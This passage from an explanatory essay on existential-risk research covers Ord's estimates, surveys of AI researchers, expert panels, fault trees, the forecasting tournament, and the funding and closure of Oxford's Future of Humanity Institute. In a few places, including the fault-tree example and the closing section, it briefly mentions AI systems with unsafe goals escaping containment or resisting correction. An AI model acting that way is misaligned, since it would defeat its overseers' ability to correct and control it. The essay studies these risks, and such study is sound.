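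One in a thousand is probably too low a guess for the share of papers with serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cited a statistical model of medical journals which suggested that editors would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they checked all journals as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher.

They also distinguished three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. In 1999, for example, NASA lost a Mars probe because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. If the theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, the model has a 99 per cent chance and the calculation has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the argument has about a 1.2 per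 cent chance of failing.

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at a conference FHI hosted spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. For that to be a fair estimate of the total risk, the second term in the formula would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody can be that sure of a piece of human reasoning.

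One reply is that the real risk could just as well be lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues answered that an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the risk to be lower. Allowing for error reduces an extremely high estimate. Someone whose argument gives a 99.9 per cent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone should also consider that the argument may be mistaken. If she gives it a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and thinks the danger would then be 10 per cent, her overall estimate drops to about 82 per cent.

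Research can still bring reassurance even though every argument might be flawed, contrary to what critics could also claim. A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, both fail only once in a million cases, and the estimate in the example falls back to about two in a billion.

The formula is more useful for exposing false precision than for producing a new estimate, because its result depends heavily on P(X|not A), which is usually a guess. If we had put that at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flawed argument would have added only one in a billion to the risk. The correction also matters much less when the starting estimate is large, as most estimates of AI risk are.

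### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He gave separate figures for the main sources, including "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with ours.

| Source | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | About 1 in 1,000 |
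| Climate change | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | About 1 in 10,000 |

The evidence is strongest for natural risks. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. Ord and two colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2019 and checked whether selection effects would undermine it.

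He estimated the risk from AI in two steps. He first used surveys of AI researchers to put the chance that machines will outperform people at nearly every task within the century at about even. He then weighed the arguments himself and judged that, if this happens, there is roughly a one in five chance that humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying the two gives one in ten. He thought that each of his risk estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent for AI.

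In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He described the direction of these changes but did not replace the table.

Other people's estimates often come with less explanation. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one such figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that numbers like this sound scientific but have no data behind them. The researcher had written "within the next decade", but Shendruk changed the figure's meaning by describing it as the chance of destruction by 2030. With Ord's two steps, a critic can at least replace one and see how the total changes.

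### Surveys of AI researchers

FHI had helped to collect the expert opinion that Ord used. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be an even chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median answer was 2040. They also asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist one day and to divide 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "existential catastrophe".

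| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

More than two thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, whose meetings Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The groups they were less likely to know were much less worried. The 18 per cent average therefore depends a good deal on whom they asked.

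Later surveys used a more systematic sample. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, and colleagues including FHI's Owain Evans wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports that 352 people replied, a response rate of 21 per cent, and that their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5 per cent.

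*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, conducted in 2023. It drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues, 15 per cent of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the forecast from the 2022 survey.

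The wording of the questions made a large difference. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast date moved to 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. The forecast was 17 years away when some respondents named the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task, and 34 years away when others gave the chance for fixed years.

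When asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Another group, asked only about cases where this happened because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The first question already covers those cases, so they cannot be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual contradicted himself, but the two medians are inconsistent.

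With a low response rate, worried people may have been keener to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation didn't mention risk, the organisers paid people to take part, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Grace ran the surveys and was defending her own work, but that median is hard to explain if worried people produced the result.

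It is less clear how familiarity with the subject affects people's answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Perhaps the arguments are persuasive, or perhaps people who are already worried seek them out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the self-selected audience at a Harvard event on AI risk had a median estimate of about 50 per cent before it began.

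In 2019 surveyors went back to some of the 2016 respondents and also questioned new ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the new respondents gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace said the results were coming soon. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023 about 35 per cent had said that slower progress would make them more optimistic, but the two questions are too different to show how far opinion has moved.

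Surveys like these show that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously. But they are poor evidence that the true risk is 5 per cent rather than 1 or 20, because AI researchers have no special training in forecasting and small changes in wording greatly change their answers.

### Expert panels at Cambridge

In structured expert elicitation, organisers collect opinions as they would in a survey, but also try to improve them by following a set procedure that limits individual and group bias. The best-known version is the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A panel answers questions over two or more rounds, and between rounds a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Panellists who give extreme answers have to justify them.

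Bonnie Wintle, who worked at CSER and co-wrote its 2018 classification of catastrophes, helped to develop a newer version called IDEA, which doesn't push the panel towards agreement. It has four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and gives a private estimate, usually with a lowest and highest plausible value.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows everyone the estimates, and the panel argues about the evidence and about what the question means.
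3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second answers, often by averaging them.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a laboratory accident will start a pandemic within ten years. Their first answers are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 30 per cent. In the discussion, they learn that the fifth expert included secret military laboratories, which the others hadn't thought of. Their second answers are 2, 4, 5, 5 and 14 per cent. The average falls only from 7.4 to 6 per cent, but the panel now knows why its members disagreed and what they would need to investigate next.

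Careful questioning can also get answers from people who would otherwise refuse. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes how David Manheim interviewed infectious disease specialists about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. Many denied that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and then what properties such a disease would need. In the end only one still thought it impossible, and that expert could now give a reason, that public health services would always stop it in time. None would let him quote them, for fear of damaging their reputations.

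Horizon scanning uses similar steps to find new problems before they become urgent. Participants suggest issues, score them privately, discuss the highest-scoring ones and then score them again. In a 2017 scan of biological engineering, Wintle and colleagues started with 70 issues and chose 20 that were new, could matter worldwide and were little known outside the field. Researchers at FHI and CSER consulted experts less formally, through a workshop, for their 2018 report on the malicious use of AI.

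A scan can help a government decide what to look into, but it gives no probabilities. Both methods also depend on who takes part. A panel can share a blind spot, and members may defer to a confident colleague or soften an unusual view to avoid delaying the group. According to Beard and colleagues, nobody had used Delphi to produce a numerical estimate of existential risk as of 2020, although they thought it was one of the more promising ways to do so.

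### Baum's fault trees

In risk analysis, Baum and Barrett's own field, engineers often use fault trees to study how a complicated system could fail. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works backwards through the events that could cause it. An "and" gate means all of the events below it must happen, and an "or" gate means any one of them is enough.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017) uses a fault tree to map how an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence and cause a catastrophe. The tree covers the AI and the people around it, including whether they can contain it and whether they have given it safe goals. It also marks where someone could intervene.

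A much smaller tree with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose catastrophe requires that someone builds a superintelligence (50 per cent), that its goals are unsafe, and that containment fails (50 per cent). Its goals could be unsafe because the designers got them wrong (30 per cent) or because they changed later as the system modified itself (15 per cent). Either is enough, so the chance of unsafe goals is 1 − (0.70 × 0.85), or about 40 per cent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 10 per cent.

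The analyst can now compare remedies. Halving the chance that containment fails would lower the total to about 5 per cent, while cutting design errors from 30 to 10 per cent would lower it to about 6 per cent. If the second remedy is much cheaper, it may be the better choice.

This calculation treats the events as independent, but they may not be. A company in a hurry could make mistakes in both design and containment, in which case the true risk would be higher than the tree's estimate. In such cases, Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, which can represent how one event changes the probability of another but need even more numbers from the analyst.

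Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also used a model of this kind to study a disagreement between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was less worried. They traced it to three questions, such as whether people could judge what values an AI holds, and found that different answers greatly changed the estimated risk. Showing where two people disagree is probably the best use of a fault tree for AI at present, because nobody has reliable data for the separate events and the total is only as reliable as the opinions used to estimate them.

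### Which method should researchers use?

By 2020 there were enough estimates for someone to compare the methods behind them. Beard and colleagues collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted them into ten methods. They rated each method for rigour, for how well it handles uncertainty, for how easily a small research group could use it, and for how useful the results are to decision-makers. These are some of their ratings:

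| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

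Better methods tend to be harder to use, which may be why 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on unsupported opinion. The AI sources usually used simple surveys, so Beard and colleagues singled out AI as a subject that needed structured elicitation. One of their examples of an individual judgement without clear reasoning came from CSER's own Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century.

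Estimates based on data can also disagree. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that experiments on dangerous flu viruses would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also found that researchers kept citing poor estimates when better ones existed. They suspected that people left out their reasoning and uncertainty because showing either could make them look less credible.

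The ratings are informal, and the reviewer, who was from CSER, perhaps unsurprisingly favoured a method his colleagues had worked on. But he was hard on the whole field, including CSER.

Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, praised the review and added two main points. First, researchers can't separate the probability of a catastrophe from its severity. To estimate the chance of a nuclear war so bad that civilisation never recovers, rather than the chance of any nuclear war, an analyst must know how severe nuclear wars could be and how much damage humanity can withstand. Second, better analysis will need large investments, so somebody has to decide when it is worth paying for.

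Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigour trades off against ease of use, but thought the field was doing badly enough that it could improve on both at once. Stating assumptions and levels of confidence takes very little effort. They were more uneasy about Baum's terms, because "existential catastrophe" can be a factual description or a judgement about what would be a terrible loss. The old argument over definitions underlies this concern and also affects the numbers, since two people can agree on every fact about a war and still give it different probabilities of being existential.

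### An outside test

The Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organisation that studies prediction, tested experts' views in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of short-term prediction. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the work, so the tournament was not entirely independent of the field's donors.

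*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better. Because nobody would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction, they scored participants on the long-run questions by how well they predicted each other's answers.

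They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts for 2100, with the answers on AI and nuclear war coming from experts in each subject:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
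| Catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI, where the experts put the probability of extinction about eight times as high as the other group did. Months of argument hardly changed this, as the online reference site Longterm Wiki also notes. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes structured discussion will bring people together. The participants may have disagreed about something more basic than the evidence, such as how much to trust a chain of reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

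Once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute examined whether the better forecasters were more or less worried than the others. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

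The experts, who gave higher estimates of risk, were better at predicting AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, although the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most individual forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between how accurate people had been and how much existential risk they expected. More questions will have answers in 2030, but those will test predictions over only eight years, rather than eighty.

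The institute has since set up a regular panel of AI experts, called LEAP, whose first report also had a problem with wording. It gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that the experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, and the institute corrected the report.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters matters less than it seems for some decisions. In a world of about eight billion people, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 per cent chance means 240 million. Either would justify spending a lot on AI safety. Under the principle Price calls *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a danger this large deserves attention even at a low probability.

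The gap matters more to a donor choosing between AI and nuclear war. Both groups thought AI was more likely to cause extinction. But for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first and the experts ranked AI first. The donor would have to decide for herself which group to believe and which kind of disaster to count. A fault tree or an expert panel may help her more, because people who disagree about the total risk can still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most.

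## How did universities, funders and hiring shape each institute?

An institute needs trained staff to run expert panels or build fault trees, and none of these institutes could hire freely. Host departments decided which candidates were acceptable, while donors decided the number of posts and, often, what the people in them had to study. FHI was the most constrained by both because it outgrew the faculty that housed it.

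### Departments and disciplines

The journalist Tom Ough reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy but came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for anyone whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. The university also favoured candidates with conventional academic careers, which he says sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

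FHI avoided having to ask philosophers to appoint specialists from other fields by recruiting people early in their careers. Its Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, gave promising researchers two years to explore. That year FHI also began to fund Oxford doctoral students whose work was close to its own, including students of law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. These students were taking degrees elsewhere in the university, so FHI could draw on their disciplines without having to appoint them.

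CSER's own researchers came from a wider mix of fields. Six of them, each from a different field, wrote the 2018 classification of catastrophes. A joint paper is better evidence of mixing than a staff list, since colleagues may never work together. Of the six, only Avin was among the 18 full-time staff CSER listed in January 2025. Two had become alumni, Ó hÉigeartaigh was running an AI programme, and Rees and the conservation biologist William Sutherland sat on the advisory board. The centre also listed 29 alumni and 26 research affiliates, among them GCRI's Baum. Much of its range therefore came from people who stayed only for a time or worked mainly elsewhere.

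GPI combined fewer disciplines and tied them more closely to ordinary departments. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt credited Greaves with building a community of academics in philosophy and economics. GPI later added psychology. Its staff and affiliates published in established journals such as *Ethics* and *Econometrica*. GPI reported that its pre-doctoral training programme for economists sent people on to Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Someone who spent two years at GPI could return to a normal academic career, which was less certain for a generalist at FHI.

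CHAI drew on the narrowest range of disciplines, but its computer scientists could judge one another's work by the standards of a single field. By contrast, CSER's lawyers and ecologists first had to agree on what counted as a good answer.

### What FHI did for its money

James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for FHI's first three years. The money reached FHI through what became the Oxford Martin School, which supports research across the university. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

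FHI's researchers did some of their work mainly to satisfy grants. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union funded ENHANCE, a project on human enhancement. The researchers wrote the required papers and tried to keep time for questions they cared about more. In an online comment that Sandberg quotes, one staff member explained that without unrestricted money they had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to win them, and that private donors might then see that work as a reason not to give.

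Another such project came from Amlin, a reinsurance company (one that insures other insurers). Insurers shared the same few imperfect catastrophe models, so a mistake in one could hurt the whole industry at once. FHI helped develop a way to score this danger, and the work was completed in 2015. Sandberg judges it useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which passed it to another Oxford institute. It was at least related to *Probing the Improbable*, FHI's earlier work on flawed arguments.

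The Martin School's second grant was partly useful to FHI's work on AI. It paid for a programme on future technology, whose best-known product, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation, had little to do with extinction. But the programme also brought Vincent Müller to Oxford, where he was responsible for much of the success of FHI's AI conferences and co-wrote the survey of AI experts with Bostrom.

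Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. The sums he gives for these sources total a little over £4 million. His breakdown can't be complete, because these sources don't include ENHANCE or the grants that FHI's researchers won in 2015.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
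| FHI | Oxford Martin School, 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Starting and running the institute |
| FHI | Oxford Martin School, 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Future technology and its social effects |
| FHI | Amlin, 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| FHI | Private individuals, before 2016 | £0.76m | Donations |
| FHI researchers | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $1.8m | AI research |
| FHI | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
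| FHI | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | £1.6m | General support |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy, 2018 | £13.3m | Expansion, much of it never spent |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | £10m | Starting the centre |
| CSER | Future of Life Institute, announced 2023 | $1m | Chiefly a five-year post for a director |
| GPI | Open Philanthropy and two private donors, 2018 | £4m | Starting the institute |
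| GPI | Open Philanthropy, later grants | £4.5m | Operating costs |

The European Research Council's grant suited FHI better than Amlin's. It funded a search for something better than the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from an action whose dangers they don't understand. But it still covered only one project. Open Philanthropy's money came with few conditions and let researchers set up their own teams with wide autonomy, including one on biological risks. FHI reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

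The 2018 grant was about three times everything FHI had received from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors before 2016. The donation behind it was the largest in the Faculty's history at the time. FHI never spent a large part of the grant because the Faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring altogether.

### Money at the other institutes

The Cambridge centres drew on a broader set of funders. £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues to open a second centre instead of expanding CSER's remit. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported research at CSER on how science handles extreme risks. CSER still needed money from inside the field to fill its most senior post. According to the Future of Life Institute's grant summary, CSER could not have recruited its next director without the grant, though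 that claim suits both the donor and the recipient.

GPI never had a lean period like FHI's. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* reports that it started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million from two private donors. Open Philanthropy later gave more for operating costs, so GPI's philosophers did not have to take on insurance work to pay their salaries. But GPI depended heavily on one foundation, as FHI had come to do.

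### Currie's case against ordinary incentives

Templeton supported Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, which explains why researchers on this subject keep running into trouble with grant panels and faculties. Currie compares science to a search across a landscape of possible solutions. In a cold search, people methodically try ideas close to the ones they already hold, while in a hot search they jump to distant ones. For example, most people shown the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 search cold and guess that 9 comes next, although nothing in the sequence requires it. Someone searching hot would also try rules that look unlikely or have failed before.

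Currie thinks modern science rewards cold searches. Scientists need their peers' approval to win grants, publish papers and get jobs. Grant panels like to see goals and probable results in advance, which counts against open-ended work. The leading journals in each field prefer papers on its core questions, so a paper that combines two fields tends to appear somewhere less prestigious. In Britain only three or four in every hundred doctoral students will get a permanent university post, which gives them good reason to avoid risky research. Currie also borrows CSER co-founder Price's idea of a "reputation trap", in which a respected scientist loses standing merely by taking a disreputable idea seriously.

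For many subjects this does no harm, because cold searches are efficient. Currie argues that existential risk is different because the events have no precedent and involve systems, such as trade, climate and politics, that disrupt one another in ways nobody can isolate and test. Researchers also don't know which dangers to include, so they need to explore widely before they exploit what they have found.

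He calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want from it, given the particular difficulties of the subject. This standard applies to the incentives, not the scientists, who may be responding sensibly to bad ones. If a young researcher avoids studying existential risk to protect her career, the fault lies with her university's incentives rather than with her.

Currie admits that his argument is informal and his list of causes speculative. He mentions a few reforms, such as grants reserved for exploratory research, but leaves the choice of remedies to later work. He also cites a mathematical model that gives reason to doubt that more competition always makes science more conservative. He offers no measurements of how much each feature of science discourages hot searches, so his claims about this are less convincing than his claim that existential risk research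 needs such searches.

### Was FHI well-adapted?

Bostrom had been trying to remove many of these pressures since 2005. His staff didn't have to teach, and over time they felt less need to publish in the usual way. According to Sandberg, FHI valued qualities such as insight, intellectual honesty and curiosity about other disciplines, and played down things such as credentials and mainstream acceptance. It tolerated eccentrics. Its researchers filled whiteboards with ideas about AI safety, predictions about interstellar war and speculation about what music would be like if time had more than one dimension. Currie's definition is hard to apply to such a place because, as he concedes, it doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one.

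FHI's contracts don't fit Currie's argument as well. Most lasted two or three years, and FHI offered only about 30 per cent of recruits an extension. Sandberg defends short contracts on the grounds that they put off careerists and let FHI take a chance on unusual people, since Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. But Currie would expect insecure researchers to choose safe topics, because most would soon need another job and have to consider what their next employer would want.

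A short contract makes it less risky for a director to hire an unusual candidate, but riskier for that candidate to pursue an unusual idea, because they will soon need another job. How much riskier depends on who might hire them next. A researcher whose only likely employers are philosophy departments has good reason to write philosophy papers. By the late 2010s, FHI's researchers could also hope for jobs at AI companies, think tanks and effective altruist charities, and many took them. These prospects probably did as much to free them from academic caution as any of FHI's own rules.

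Currie also distinguishes creative individuals from a creative group. Cautious scholars can together explore a wide range of ideas if they start from very different places, while bold ones may all pursue similar ideas. Bostrom and Sandberg had belonged to the same online transhumanist group before either worked at FHI, and Bostrom chose the early staff. CSER's ecologists and lawyers were perhaps more conventional individually, but they started further apart, so FHI was not obviously the more creative group by Currie's definition.

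FHI remained exposed to the risks of centralised funding when it replaced grant panels with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that shared its aims. This freed its researchers from academic fashion, but a change of mind at the foundation could have hurt them as badly as a hostile review.

### How FHI closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lost its university's support while it still had its funder's. Its closing statement describes "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. The Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

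Sandberg reports that after both the university and the funder had approved one small grant, FHI's administrators still had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. They named this amount of work "the Oxford". He also accepts part of the blame, saying that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics, misjudged several messages to other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

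In statements to the Oxford Times and the student newspaper Cherwell, Oxford praised FHI's contribution but gave no reason for closing it. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the decision followed a review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research", and the statement to Cherwell called it a "difficult decision". Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had privately said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

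The fullest reporting by an outsider is in Ough's book and an earlier version of the story, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Every former staff member he spoke to believed the freeze was meant to restrict their work. They thought relations had worsened after a new chair took over the Faculty in 2018. The chair declined to comment. But FHI also received its largest Open Philanthropy grant that year, so the strain may have come as much from its sudden growth as from any one person.

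Ough also found that FHI had irritated the university in small ways. Its staff used the wrong email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

The quarrels stemmed from a disagreement about what good work was. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This is a small-scale example of the mismatch Currie describes, because FHI was part of a Faculty with different incentives.

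The rules also hindered FHI's work. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project there, and a donor offered money to extend it to the whole world before the second wave. Part of the money would have paid software engineers outside Oxford. The university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened. Kulveit came to worry that the same thing would happen with other risks, because academic grants take too long to arrange in an emergency.

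FHI's attempts to fix its problems with Oxford sometimes made them worse. It asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and the request was badly received. In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. Senior staff discussed hiring a chief executive, joining a college, moving to the physics department or leaving Oxford. The governance team left in 2021, but the others valued the Oxford name and stayed. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

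The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the controversy over an old email of Bostrom's did further harm, but both came at least two years after the freeze began, so they can't have caused it. Oxford also told Bostrom that the email played no part in the closure.

This account leans towards FHI. Most of Ough's named sources had worked there, the magazine that published his article receives money from Open Philanthropy, and nobody from the Faculty has publicly given its side. It is still more useful than FHI's own statement, because many of the criticisms come from people who admired the institute. These criticisms suggest that both sides were at fault, because the Faculty could not run an organisation of that size and kind, and Bostrom gave too little attention to the Faculty even though it could shut FHI down.

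Oxford's next decisions suggest that the subject was not the problem. Within four months it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with entirely new staff. In March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025), Open Philanthropy recommended £4.25 million for a programme on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Ough had contrasted FHI with GPI, which he called "more academically legible" and which seemed to have survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, but GPI closed within weeks of his book's printing. Its closure shows that a conventional list of publications was not enough to keep an institute open. GPI has published no reason for closing, so the closure doesn't show that the Faculty was hostile to such work.

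### CSER's new home

Cambridge, by contrast, built a larger organisation around its centre. In November 2023 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) became one of three founding centres of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) describes the aim as bringing disciplines together. The arrangement also has an administrative advantage. CSER's co-ordinator is also the institute's deputy manager, so the centre has administrators whose job is partly to maintain good relations with the rest of the university. FHI had nobody in that position after its own operations staff left, only a part-time administrator on loan from the Faculty.

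CSER also started a master's degree in global risk. Teaching takes time away from research, and Bostrom had spared his staff from it. But it gives a university a reason to keep a centre whether or not donors support it, and it creates posts that departments recognise. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a Cambridge policy network's list of the centre's members, includes an assistant professor in global risk and resilience. Teaching protects the centre only partly, since CSER advertised one such post with funding for an initial four years.

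The choice of directors moved the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk further from FHI's model. Matthew Connelly, who took over in July 2023, was a historian from Columbia University, where he had led a research programme on the history and future of planetary threats, according to the centre's *CSER new Director* (2023). He was writing a book that covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change alongside apocalyptic movements. The Future of Life Institute's grant had funded the director's post for five years, but Connelly had a successor in less than two.

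S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became CSER's director in March 2025. Her research covers nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She was already a CSER affiliate and had written with Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons. Two months after she arrived, the centre advertised for a research assistant to help her with AI and nuclear security. The job was part-time and initially for twelve months, a shorter contract than most at FHI.

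## Which institutes did technical research on AI safety, and what did they produce?

Few of the institutes hired the mathematicians and computer scientists that technical AI safety requires. FHI began hiring them in 2011, CHAI's senior staff were nearly all computer scientists, and MIRI worked outside the universities. All three studied why a capable machine might resist correction and how its designers could prevent that. FHI and MIRI mostly tried to add safe behaviour to a machine with a fixed goal, whereas CHAI's researchers wanted the machine to be unsure what its goal should be. A smaller technical group at Cambridge worked on measuring what AI systems can do.

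### From a chapter to *Superintelligence*

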